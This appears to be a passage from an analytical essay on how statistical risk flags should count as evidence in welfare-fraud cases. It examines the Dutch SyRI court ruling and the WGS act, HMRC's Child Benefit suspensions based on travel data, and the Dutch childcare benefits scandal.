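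DNA evidence is a difficulty for Smith's test. Police sometimes find a suspect only by running a crime-scene sample through a database, which lawyers call a cold hit. The chance of a coincidental match may be one in many millions, but a coincidence needs no special explanation, so Smith accepts that his test would block a conviction on the match alone. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if a cold hit fails the test, virtually no other evidence used at trial can pass it. Fingerprints, for example, can also match by coincidence. Smith's test is still useful to a claimant, because it requires an official to say what would have to be true if she were innocent.

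### The case for trusting the odds

Some philosophers think our reaction to these cases is mistaken. Enoch and colleagues ask which of two criminal justice systems you would choose for your children: one that convicts only on the kind of evidence philosophers approve of, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Chiao adds that supposedly individual evidence also rests on generalisations. A judge who refuses a man bail because he uses drugs and has no job is relying on beliefs about people like him, and those beliefs may be untested.

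Courts also use statistics more than the bus cases suggest. According to *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, they treat statistical evidence as sufficient in claims over exposure to harmful substances. Refusing statistical evidence can protect the powerful. In McCleskey v Kemp (1987), a man on death row in Georgia offered an analysis showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed black victims. As Chiao recounts, the US Supreme Court held that even if the analysis was sound, it did not show that any official had discriminated against him. A court could give the same answer to a claimant who tries to prove that a risk model is biased.

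These are good reasons not to ban statistical evidence, but weaker reasons for deciding Ms Kerr's case on a flag. The philosophers' examples assume that the probability is known, whereas hers depends on the choice of group and on figures the agency may never have measured. The examples also assume that no better evidence exists. The driver in Winthrop had no way to find the bus, but the agency can ask Ms Kerr who the man is, and it should if accuracy is what matters.

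### Twenty weak indicators

When an agency links data to combine many facts about one household, the strength of the evidence depends on whether those facts are independent. Suppose Ms Kerr has twenty indicators, each twice as common in households with an undeclared partner as in others. At a base rate of 2 per cent, the odds that she has a partner start at 1 to 49. If the indicators are independent, they multiply those odds by 2^20, or about a million, to roughly 21,000 to 1. But if the twenty indicators are really five independent facts, each recorded in four databases, the multiplier is only 2^5, or 32, and the probability is about 40 per cent, although an official sees the same list in both cases.

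Even if the probability is high, one can still ask whether the evidence is about her. Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, adds statistics to the blue bus case. Blue runs 75 per cent of the buses on the route and Red runs 25 per cent. The bus left marks from a brand of tyre fitted to 90 per cent of Blue's buses and 5 per cent of Red's, and a hubcap of a type found on 96 per cent of Blue's and 2 per cent of Red's. If tyres and hubcaps are independent, the odds that the bus was Blue's are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1. Ross finds it hard to accept that the victim should lose, and argues that the leading theories cannot explain why this case differs from the original.

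He suspects that the difference is partly psychological. People can build a story from tyre marks and a lost hubcap, and they find a story convincing because it takes effort to imagine it false at every step. He adds that the same explanation casts doubt on our preference for eyewitnesses, who also tell stories. A caseworker reading a list of twenty indicators might be persuaded in the same way, since it is easy to build a story about a secret relationship from post addressed to a man and a car parked elsewhere.

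But a red bus would probably have left different tyre marks and a different hubcap. Ross does not address this when he says that the evidence would have been the same if a red bus had caused the crash. He is right about the market shares, but they describe only the population that the bus came from, whereas tyre marks and a hubcap are traces of the crash itself.

Indicators in linked data divide in the same way. Some describe the kind of household Ms Kerr has, such as her income, the size of her home and how long she has lived in the area. These are among the known inputs to Denmark's "really single" model, and they would mostly be the same whether or not a partner had moved in. Twenty of them could put her in a small group with a high base rate, but they would still show only that she resembles people who have undeclared partners. Other indicators could be traces of a partner, such as post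 addressed to a man at her home or a joint bank account. We learn more about Ms Kerr herself from one good trace than from any number of background facts, although the trace may raise the probability that she has a partner by less.

The distinction also affects how she can respond to a flag. She can explain a trace, for example by saying that the post is for her brother and producing his lease abroad. Smith notes that further evidence can remove normic support, and the lease might do that. She has no comparable answer to living in a small flat on a low income, because it is true and there is nothing to explain. A total score does not show which kind of indicator put her over the cut-off.

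### Investigating, suspending and punishing

How strong the evidence should be depends on what the agency wants to do with it. Thomson compares the loss from acting on a claim that turns out to be false with the loss from failing to act on one that is true. The more the first exceeds the second, the surer one has to be. If M is the loss from a mistaken action, O the loss from a mistaken failure to act and p the probability that the person is ineligible, acting does less expected harm than waiting when:

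p > M / (M + O)

If an unnecessary enquiry does a ninth as much harm as a missed case, the agency should investigate anyone whose probability is above 10 per cent, so a flag from the medium cut-off, at 25 per cent, is enough. If wrongly stopping a family's income is twice as bad as continuing to pay an ineligible one, the threshold for suspension is 67 per cent. If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold for punishment is 91 per cent. These ratios are illustrations, but any plausible set would put the three actions in the same order.

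*The Philosophy of Legal Proof* argues that almost any account of proof has sharp cutoffs, because a small difference in the evidence can turn an unreasonable doubt into a reasonable one. A numerical threshold only makes the cutoff visible, though it may seem arbitrary that a claimant at 66 per cent keeps her benefit while one at 68 per cent loses it.

The kind of evidence matters as well as its strength. Bare statistics are least troubling as a reason to investigate, because the agency is deciding where to look and has not yet concluded anything about Ms Kerr. Enoch and colleagues say that some decisions about allocating resources may raise no suspicion at all when they rest on statistics. An investigation also preserves people's incentive to be honest, provided the outcome depends on what the official finds. But at the medium cut-off, 49,000 eligible people would have to answer questions,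 and if most of them came from one group, that group would bear most of the burden.

Suspension is the hardest of the three to judge. Agencies can present it as a temporary step rather than a finding, but a back payment in June may not do much to help a parent who cannot pay the rent in March. The loss from a mistake grows each week, so a suspension of a few days after a warning needs less evidence than one with no end date. If the agency in the example suspended everyone flagged at the medium cut-off, three out of four of those suspended would be eligible. Even at the very high cut-off, 980 eligible households would lose their income. It would be safer to treat the flag as a reason to ask Ms Kerr about the post, and to consider suspension only if her answer, or her failure to give one, strengthens the case for it.

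Punishment needs the strongest proof. Thomson cites a survey in which judges expressed "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. Almost a third chose certainty, and over two thirds chose 95 per cent or less. A flag for ineligibility is further from that standard than its precision suggests, because fraud also requires dishonesty. If half of the ineligible people on the medium list had made an honest mistake, the chance that a flagged person had committed fraud would be about 12 per cent. A higher cut-off might raise that figure, but low water use and a car at another address would still be no evidence of what Ms Kerr knew or intended when she filled in the form.

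## SyRI and the ruling against it

The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to find fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It scored people with a model that neither they nor the judges who later heard the case could examine. The Ministry of Social Affairs ran SyRI at the request of municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other public bodies. Several civil-rights groups sued the State, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked, but it did not find that SyRI flagged the wrong people.

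### From water meters to 17 categories of data

Ms Kerr's water readings have a Dutch precedent. In 2005 a project called Waterproof checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. It linked water companies' consumption figures to residence details and to the pollution units water boards use to set their charges. The data protection authority criticised the linkage, so the social security investigation service set up a separate environment, known as the "black box", where it linked files and developed risk profiles for regional intervention teams until 2010.

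These teams brought together municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and others under a national steering group, the Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams (LSI), set up in 2003. Between 2008 and 2014 they ran 160 projects and used SyRI or its precursors in 22. They completed 21 of those 22, and 19 of the completed projects examined addresses in a particular neighbourhood. Parliament did not give SyRI its own legal basis until January 2014, nine years after Waterproof began. Five more projects followed from 2015, including ones in Rotterdam, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel.

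A decree listed the 17 categories of data that SyRI could use: work, fines and other sanctions, tax, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, trade, housing, identity, civic integration, compliance history, education funding, pensions, reintegration duties, debts, benefits and allowances, permits, and whether a person had health insurance. Many of the definitions specify what the data can establish without naming a source. Housing data, for example, are data that can establish where somebody actually lives, which on its face could include a water meter reading. The decree allowed no other categories, but the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that the list left out.

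### How a project ran

A project started when two or more public bodies asked the minister to use SyRI. They had to name the purpose, the data, the indicators and the risk model in advance. The decree's explanatory memorandum gave a good reason for this: linking records without such limits could become a fishing expedition. But the bodies named the indicators only to the minister. The public got a notice in the official gazette that a project was starting, and some residents may have received a letter, though no law required one.

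In the first phase, the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, combined the files. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and kept a separate key file showing which code belonged to whom. A computer then compared the coded records with the risk model and produced "potential hits". The agency used the key to identify the people and addresses behind these hits and sent their data to the ministry. It then had four weeks to destroy its remaining project files.

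In the second phase, analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate studied the flagged records, called "potential hits", and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then sent a "risk report" on each of these cases to the bodies that had asked for the project. If the analysts dropped a case, the ministry had to destroy the data within four weeks of completing the analysis. Risk reports stayed in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for them.

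The coding protected the privacy only of people who scored below the cut-off, whose names the Inspectorate never received. The agency restored the identity of everyone with a potential hit, including people the model had wrongly flagged.

The bodies also had to tell the minister within 20 months what the risk reports had led to, so that he could evaluate the model. This feedback could reveal wrong flags but not fraud among people the model had not flagged. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", so the feedback also could not show how the model would perform elsewhere.

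### Points for improbable facts

During the case, the State explained that the risk model consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off. Each indicator was worth a number of points that depended partly on how improbable it was, with rarer facts worth more.

An indicator is stronger evidence of ineligibility the more common it is among ineligible people relative to eligible ones, so rarity by itself is a poor measure. Suppose one household in 1,000 rents three garages, and this is equally common among eligible and ineligible claimants. Renting them is then no evidence of ineligibility, but a score based on rarity would give it many points. Suppose a second fact applies to 60 per cent of ineligible claimants and 10 per cent of eligible ones, which means it multiplies the odds of ineligibility by 6. If 2 per cent of claimants are ineligible, about 11 per cent of all claimants have this second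 fact in their records, so it would earn far fewer points than the garages.

Rarity is more useful in record linkage, because two records of the same person nearly always agree on the surname, even when it is unusual. There is no similar guarantee that people who commit fraud will have unusual garages.

The State may have answered this when it said that rarity was only one factor, that the Inspectorate had validated the model, and that the indicators had worked in practice. If the Inspectorate had compared the indicators with the outcomes of investigations, it could have removed the useless ones. But the State did not show the court any validation.

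The examples of indicators that the government gave parliament do not settle the matter either. One was a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year. Another was a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles in a short time. A third was two people registered at different addresses "while in fact they are living at the same address". This third example describes the fraud itself rather than the data that would reveal it, so it is not an indicator.

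### Why the secrecy decided the case

The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, a technique in which a computer learns complex patterns for itself. The State replied that SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, but refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people might adjust their behaviour. The court said it could not assess whether the State's description was correct. It assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation would have allowed it.

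The court therefore reviewed the legislation, not the model. It agreed with the State that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology to do it. It also accepted that there was a pressing social need, given uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. Nor did it find linking files and using risk profiles unlawful in themselves. A higher tribunal had already approved cases in which agencies exchanged limited data and could justify their profiles with objective criteria.

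The remaining question was whether the legislation struck a fair balance between these aims and the intrusion into private life. The court gave particular weight to the effect of a risk report. An agency could not base a sanction on the report alone, and a report did not always lead to an investigation. But a report could stay on the register for two years without the person knowing, because the legislation did not require anyone to tell her. She could find out only if she asked or if an investigation followed. The court concluded that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though it did not change her legal position.

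If Ms Kerr had lived in a SyRI neighbourhood, she could still have appealed against a cut in her benefit, but the risk report would have been much harder to challenge. The court found it difficult to see how anyone could defend themselves against one, because nobody outside the government could verify the steps that led to it. It raised the same concern about people whose data SyRI processed without producing a report, since they could not tell whether the government had used their data on proper grounds.

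The Inspectorate's human check did not solve the problem. Analysts looked for false positives and false negatives, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

The court's second group of objections concerned the amount of data. Each participating body judged whether its own files were necessary for a project, but no independent person assessed all the files together beforehand. This is a serious gap in a system that links files, because the intrusion comes largely from combining them, as in Ms Kerr's case. The LSI advised the minister on each project, but its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The State had also carried out one privacy assessment for the legislation as a whole, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied. It did not adequately explain why it had not done one for each of the five projects.

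The court objected to the government keeping the model secret without "further legal safeguards to compensate". It did not insist that the government publish the model, so a confidential examination by an independent body might have been enough, though the court did not say so.

### What the court did not decide

The claimants, supported by the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, argued that SyRI discriminated against and stigmatised poor neighbourhoods, because investigators who look only in those neighbourhoods will seem to confirm their bad reputation. The court agreed that SyRI might make connections based on bias, for example against people with a low income or an immigration background, but did not find that it had done so. It found that nobody could assess whether the legislation controlled this risk, because the indicators and the model were secret. It also said that using SyRI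 only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate.

Some accounts of the case miss this. Human Rights Pulse's *Dutch court finds SyRI algorithm violates human rights norms in landmark case* discusses it under a heading about discrimination in low-income neighbourhoods and describes SyRI as aimed exclusively at low-income and minority citizens. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* wrongly reports that the court found the government's interests too weak to justify the intrusion and ordered it to stop using SyRI. The court accepted those interests, and instead of ordering a stop, it declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the successful claimants and the people whose interests they represent. The lack of an order may make little practical difference, because a minister can hardly keep running a system that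 has lost its legal basis. The court's reasoning matters more, because a government could respond to it with a more open system that serves the same purpose.

The court did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough for people to foresee its effects, whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, or whether SyRI infringed the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. Those two rights bear most directly on challenging a finding, so the judgment is weaker authority for a claimant's appeal than the court's remarks about people defending themselves suggest.

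The court also refused to make the State disclose the risk models used in two projects. It said that the claimants could ask for them through the administrative courts, and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not create a duty to release them. The claimants had won because nobody could examine the model, but they still could not examine it after the ruling. The court declined to order the State to destroy all the data it had collected, partly because the demand was too general.

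The court did not rule on the claims of two writers who had sued as private citizens, because they gave no facts connecting themselves to data in SyRI. A resident of one of the project neighbourhoods might have been able to show a connection, but few people could know that SyRI had processed their data. The case went ahead because Dutch law allows interest groups to sue on behalf of others.

### Criticisms of the ruling

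The weakest part of the judgment is its treatment of whether SyRI worked. The claimants said that the projects had produced no results. The court replied that case law did not require the State to establish effectiveness beforehand to show a pressing need. That may be right about need, but effectiveness also matters when weighing the benefits of SyRI against the intrusion. The fraud figures measure the size of the problem, not how much of it SyRI found. If 80 per cent of risk reports had led to proven fraud, the intrusion would be much easier to defend than if 5 per cent had. The participating bodies had a duty to report their results to the minister, so the State should have been able to supply a figure. The court could have counted the lack of one against the State without seeing any part of the model.

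The State also has grounds for complaint. It had argued that publishing the indicators would help people evade them, and the court recorded this argument without weighing it. Some indicators are easy to evade, for example by redirecting a letter, but a claimant cannot easily change what her employer reports to the tax authority. If the court had examined the argument more closely, it might have separated the details that the State could safely publish from those it had reason to protect. The court also acknowledged that it owed the legislature some restraint, but it struck down the provisions for lacking safeguards without specifying which safeguards would have been sufficient.

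The court can reasonably be defended on this last point, because several defects together led to its conclusion and choosing among the possible remedies is parliament's job. The court was also right not to take the State's word for how the model worked, because otherwise the State could defend any secret system by describing it as simple. Even so, the ruling is more useful to people challenging legislation than to a claimant with one wrong risk report. It also comes from a court of first instance, so other Dutch courts do not have to follow it.

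### The act on data processing by partnerships

The government was already preparing a broader law on data sharing when the court ruled, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), or Data Processing by Partnerships Act. An early draft, Raad van State's *Wetsvoorstel gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS)*, would have applied to partnerships that the government set up by decree. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, gave its opinion in November 2019, and the government replied in April 2020, according to Tweede Kamer's *Advies Afdeling advisering Raad van State en nader rapport* (2020). The bill that then went to parliament named four partnerships in the act itself. The Council gave its advice before the SyRI ruling, so the ruling was not the only reason for the changes.

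The trade publication Computable reports that the data protection authority opposed several drafts of the bill. The trade union FNV and the national council for benefit clients, which had both taken part in the SyRI case, feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden Wgs deel 1* recounts that, after further amendments, the Council of State concluded that the changes largely met its requirements. The Senate passed the bill on 18 June 2024. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it took effect on 1 March 2025.

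The four partnerships deal with threats to the financial system, unexplained or criminal wealth, organised crime, and complex cases that involve both care and public safety. Their members include the police, prosecutors, the tax authority and municipalities. The act also allows private members where a partnership cannot reasonably achieve its purpose without them. The act, Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), addresses most of the faults the court found in SyRI but leaves important details open.

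| Fault the court found in SyRI | What the WGS requires | What the act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret indicators and risk model | The partnership gives the public an accessible explanation of its patterns and indicators, or other underlying logic | How detailed the explanation must be |
| No way to verify how the model reached a result | The partnership may not use algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check | Who must be able to check them |
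| A human check that worked in secret | Before the partnership passes on a result, a person assesses whether it came about with due care | Whether the check extends to the facts of the case |
| No independent review of all the data beforehand | A committee assesses whether new kinds of processing are lawful | How independent the committee is, since the members set it up and it only advises |
| No duty to tell people about a risk report | A decree divides the GDPR's duties to inform people among the members | When a flagged person learns of the flag |

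The duty to explain patterns and indicators is the clearest break with SyRI. The act makes no exception to this duty for explanations that might help people evade detection, though it does let a partnership leave feedback on its results out of its annual report if publication would seriously endanger the partnership's aims. Someone like Ms Kerr would learn from a public explanation that a car at another address counts against people, but she would still need her own file to know whether it had counted against her.

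The ban on untraceable algorithms may be less strict than it sounds. A points table clearly satisfies it. A model made of hundreds of decision trees might also satisfy it if an expert with the data can reproduce each result, even though no claimant or judge could follow the steps. The special rules also apply only to kinds of automated analysis that the government has designated by decree, so their reach depends partly on the decree's wording.

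Other safeguards apply after the analysis. If a partnership finds an incorrect record, it must correct it at once and tell the organisation that supplied it, which could stop one mistake from spreading through several databases. Those who receive results must report at least once a year on how useful the results were. The partnership must also commission regular privacy audits and send the findings to the data protection authority. The act is looser than the SyRI rules on how long data may be kept. Partnerships may generally keep personal data for up to five years, compared with two for a SyRI risk report.

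### Neighbourhood projects after SyRI

The LSI, under which the intervention teams had used SyRI, is not one of the four partnerships. The court struck down only the provisions specific to SyRI and left in place the general power to exchange data to combat benefit fraud. The WGS does not affect data sharing that other laws allow. Projects against benefit fraud could therefore continue without SyRI and without the safeguards of the WGS.

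They did continue. Rijksoverheid (2022), the central government's website, published a privacy assessment for a neighbourhood project in which LSI partners would exchange and compare personal data. The assessment was compulsory for that project, an improvement on the single assessment the State had defended in court.

The ministry later commissioned a study of these projects, Pro Facto's *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024). The researchers reviewed documents, held interviews and examined four projects. They found that the LSI paid a lot of attention to privacy, but that participating organisations could not see how the others selected the data they shared. Each organisation was jointly responsible for the whole project, so it needed to know whether it could lawfully use what the others had sent. The court had raised much the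 same objection four years earlier, that each body reviewed only its own files.

Pro Facto found that the LSI had recorded too few measures to prevent discrimination and did not examine well enough, before, during or after a project, whether it might have discriminatory effects. Indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a particular group, received the least attention. These findings suggest that making organisations drop a secret model is not enough to make them measure whom their selections affect. They do not show that the projects discriminated, and four projects cannot represent all of them.

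The government could still bring benefit-fraud projects, including a successor to SyRI, under the WGS, because the act provides for further partnerships to combat large-scale or systematic misuse of public funds. The original text let the government designate these partnerships by decree, subject to objection by parliament. A second act, Staatsblad's *wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), followed a week later to secure parliament's involvement. As proposed, it let the minister act alone only in urgent situations, according to the Council of State's advice in the official gazette Staatscourant (2023).

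On 20 November 2026 the government sent parliament the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners' first review of the WGS's introduction. The covering letter, in 1848.nl's *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)* (2026), still describes the act as governing the original four partnerships. The justice minister must report on the act's effectiveness by March 2030. For now, the Dutch duty to explain patterns and indicators protects a person whose wealth a partnership cannot account for, but not a single parent whom an LSI project suspects of living with a partner. She has to rely on general data protection law and her right to challenge the agency's decision.

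## Who must prove what after a flag

The value of a right to challenge a decision depends partly on who has to prove the facts. The side with the burden of proof must produce evidence on a point, and loses if there isn't enough. If nobody can show whether a partner lives with Ms Kerr, she keeps her benefit if the burden is on the agency and loses it if the burden is hers.

A flag can shift the burden of proof to the claimant without any change in the law. The agency stops a payment or sends a bill, and tells the claimant that she may supply evidence if she disagrees. If she sends nothing, the agency treats the flag as a finding. Authorities in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia have done versions of this. The British and Australian schemes matched data by fixed rules, without machine learning. The Dutch tax authority used a trained model, but a rule about repayment caused much of the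 harm.

### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC might not contact them again until the child turns 16, so it relies on parents to report a move abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find parents who hadn't reported a move. At HMRC's request, the Home Office compared claimants with the passenger details that airlines collect before departure, and sent back the names of people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more.

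Both departments knew that the data had gaps. The Home Office records mainly showed intended journeys, so someone who booked a flight but never boarded could appear to have left. A family that flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. The Home Office advised HMRC to use the data only as a starting point for enquiries.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff checked the matches against Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to report wages and deduct tax, and removed people who still had a job in the UK. HMRC then opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopped their payments at once and later found 61 per cent of them ineligible.

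HMRC began a larger rollout in August 2025 with three changes. It moved the PAYE check to the end of the enquiry because the experienced staff were not yet available and it thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. By the end of October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one.

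Families had a month to reply with return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes two women who could not produce return tickets because they had not made the journey. One did not board because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and the other was in intensive care with sepsis when she was due to fly to Portugal.

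When many of the other families lost their payments, HMRC already held proof of their eligibility in another of its systems. After training the temporary staff to do a simpler PAYE check, it had reinstated 5,327 payments by the middle of November.

The flag was least reliable in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out from a local airport and come home through Dublin. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found 744 of the claimants (90 per cent) eligible. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that an HMRC director told MPs the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, too few to expose the problem.

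### Suspension before proof

HMRC told the auditors that it stopped payments immediately because it did so in similar small exercises, and it thought the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims supported this. It also wanted to prompt people to get in touch and confirm their eligibility, according to an internal report that The Detail obtained. This probably worked, since HMRC handled over 22,500 calls. But it meant that HMRC was using the loss of income to collect evidence it could have asked for before stopping payments. HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a "small additional administrational burden".

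Waiting would have cost HMRC little. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026-27 rates. If HMRC had kept paying for four weeks while it asked for evidence, and all of the roughly 9,300 families it found ineligible had two children, the extra payments would have come to about £1.7 million. HMRC puts the savings from the rollout at £60 million. It could also have tried to recover the extra payments, although this is harder once a family has emigrated.

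HMRC backdated the payments it restored and offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63. HMRC cited the low total as a sign of how claimants had fared, but it is weak evidence because families had to prove their case a second time to get compensation, and few will do that for £63.

### How many eligible families lost payments

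Published counts of the eligible families range from "over 8,000" to more than 17,000. Most of the differences have an explanation.

| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| March 2026, after correction | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

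The December count of eligible families was too high because HMRC had included people it assessed at the start but never opened an enquiry into (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*, 2026). HMRC now puts the December figure at 12,800. For the same date, The Detail gives 1,019 ineligible claimants and Dunton gives 1,109. Dunton's figure fits better with the 5,600 open cases.

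The lowest count, over 8,000 eligible claimants, comes from the National Audit Office's summary of its findings. It appears to include the 8,829 people whose eligibility HMRC confirmed by enquiry but not the 5,327 whom the PAYE check cleared. Those 5,327 people belong in the total because HMRC had suspended their payments too. The auditors also report fewer ineligible claimants than HMRC does because they counted 507 cases as open after the claimants asked HMRC to reconsider.

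According to the July figures, HMRC stopped payments to about 14,400 families who were entitled to them, roughly six in ten of those it flagged. The figures come from a letter by HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026).

### What the ineligibility rate measured

The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the rollout by counting everyone the PAYE check removed in either. On that basis, HMRC had confirmed 54 per cent of matches as ineligible in the pilot and 38 per cent in the rollout. HMRC attributed the fall to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents, from the end of October 2025. The National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the evidence threshold.

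If HMRC is right, the rate depended partly on how hard it was to prove eligibility. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 families, of whom 450 are ineligible. It demands four documents, and 430 of the ineligible families fail to satisfy it, along with 110 eligible ones who can't collect the papers in time. The agency reports that 54 per cent were ineligible. If it accepts a telephone call instead, perhaps 360 ineligible families and 20 eligible ones fail, and it reports 38 per cent. The true rate is 45 per cent in both cases.

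HMRC's explanation therefore casts as much doubt on the pilot as on the rollout. Some ineligible people may have persuaded HMRC in 2025 that they qualified, but some eligible people may have failed in 2024 because they lacked paperwork. To find out, HMRC would have to investigate a random sample of both groups thoroughly.

The telephone probably doesn't fully explain the gap either. Excluding the cases that the PAYE check cleared and those still open, the ineligible share is 61 per cent for the pilot and 51 per cent for the rollout, so the gap narrows from 16 points to 11. HMRC said the rollout's PAYE check was also less strict. A search of five years of travel could have caught families who had spent a few months abroad and come home long before.

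Many of the ineligible findings may also rest on claimants' failure to reply. In Marks's monthly table, these findings rise from 1,000 in December to 5,000 in January and 9,600 in February. HMRC ends the entitlement of people who don't reply, and in January Marks told MPs that the claimants in the 5,600 open cases had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Failure to reply is some evidence of emigration, since someone living abroad may never see a letter sent to a UK address. But a parent who has moved house, or who can't face 73 questions, may not reply either, and the table does not separate people who didn't reply from those HMRC showed to be abroad.

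Appeals considerably lowered the pilot's rate of non-compliance, so an agency that measured its success before they were decided would have overstated it. HMRC told the Treasury Committee in November 2025 that it had found non-compliance in nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), but the auditors reported a rate of 61 per cent. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14 per cent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal. That would account for the difference, because it implies an original rate of about 71 per cent.

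### The process since March 2026

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026. It now checks PAYE first, uses ferry and Channel Tunnel records as well as flight records, and leaves out claimants in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. A family has a month to answer before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before HMRC ends entitlement. The initial form has 15 questions, and HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. People who did not travel as planned can now say so. An adviser HMRC consulted had suggested asking families whether they had travelled at all.

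The claimant still has to prove that she lives in the UK, but she now keeps her income while she does it. The PAYE check doesn't help people who are self-employed or live on benefits, and The Detail reports that they make up most cases. Advisers warned that a month is short when HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. Marks compares this with 39 per cent for the first rollout, but it is too early to compare the two. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8 per cent in December to 41 per cent two months later, because HMRC cleared the people who answered before it ruled against those who didn't.

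Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years the government had forecast. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a parliamentary inquiry into how government can manage the risks of such methods.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority settles the final amount after the year ends. The law already required parents to prove what they had paid for childcare. That burden became ruinous because of how the authority responded to gaps in their evidence.

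The authority chose whom to check in several ways. From 2013, one was a risk classification model that scored new applications, trained on past ones that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why a score was high. One input to the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory.

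Other parents came under suspicion without being selected by the model. An anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and treated their customers as a group. In the best-known case, which began in 2014, the authority stopped the benefits of parents who used an agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and concluded in 2017 that it had been disproportionately harsh. Parents who sent in their papers learned that something was missing, but often did not learn what it was.

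The authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), on which it recorded signs of possible fraud by about 270,000 people without telling them. An entry could lead officials to refuse a repayment plan, and a person who didn't know about the entry had no chance to rebut it. The authority shut the list down in February 2020, and the data protection authority later fined it €3.7 million.

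The rule on repayment was all or nothing. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and she has to pay the other €1,000 but can prove that she paid only €800 of it. The authority reclaimed all €9,000 in such cases, rather than reducing the benefit a little. It reasoned that a parent who had not shown that she paid the full cost had no right to any benefit. Over several years, such demands could reach tens of thousands of euros.

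Appeals failed for so long mainly because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment. A parent could therefore win every argument about the size of the gap and still lose the case. The courts also depended on the authority for the file, and the authority did not always hand over everything relevant. In October 2019 the Council of State changed its position and held that the authority could consider proportionality and reclaim less than the full amount.

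In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed the administrative courts as well as ministers, officials and parliament. The government resigned the following month. The Council of State's judges later acknowledged that they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

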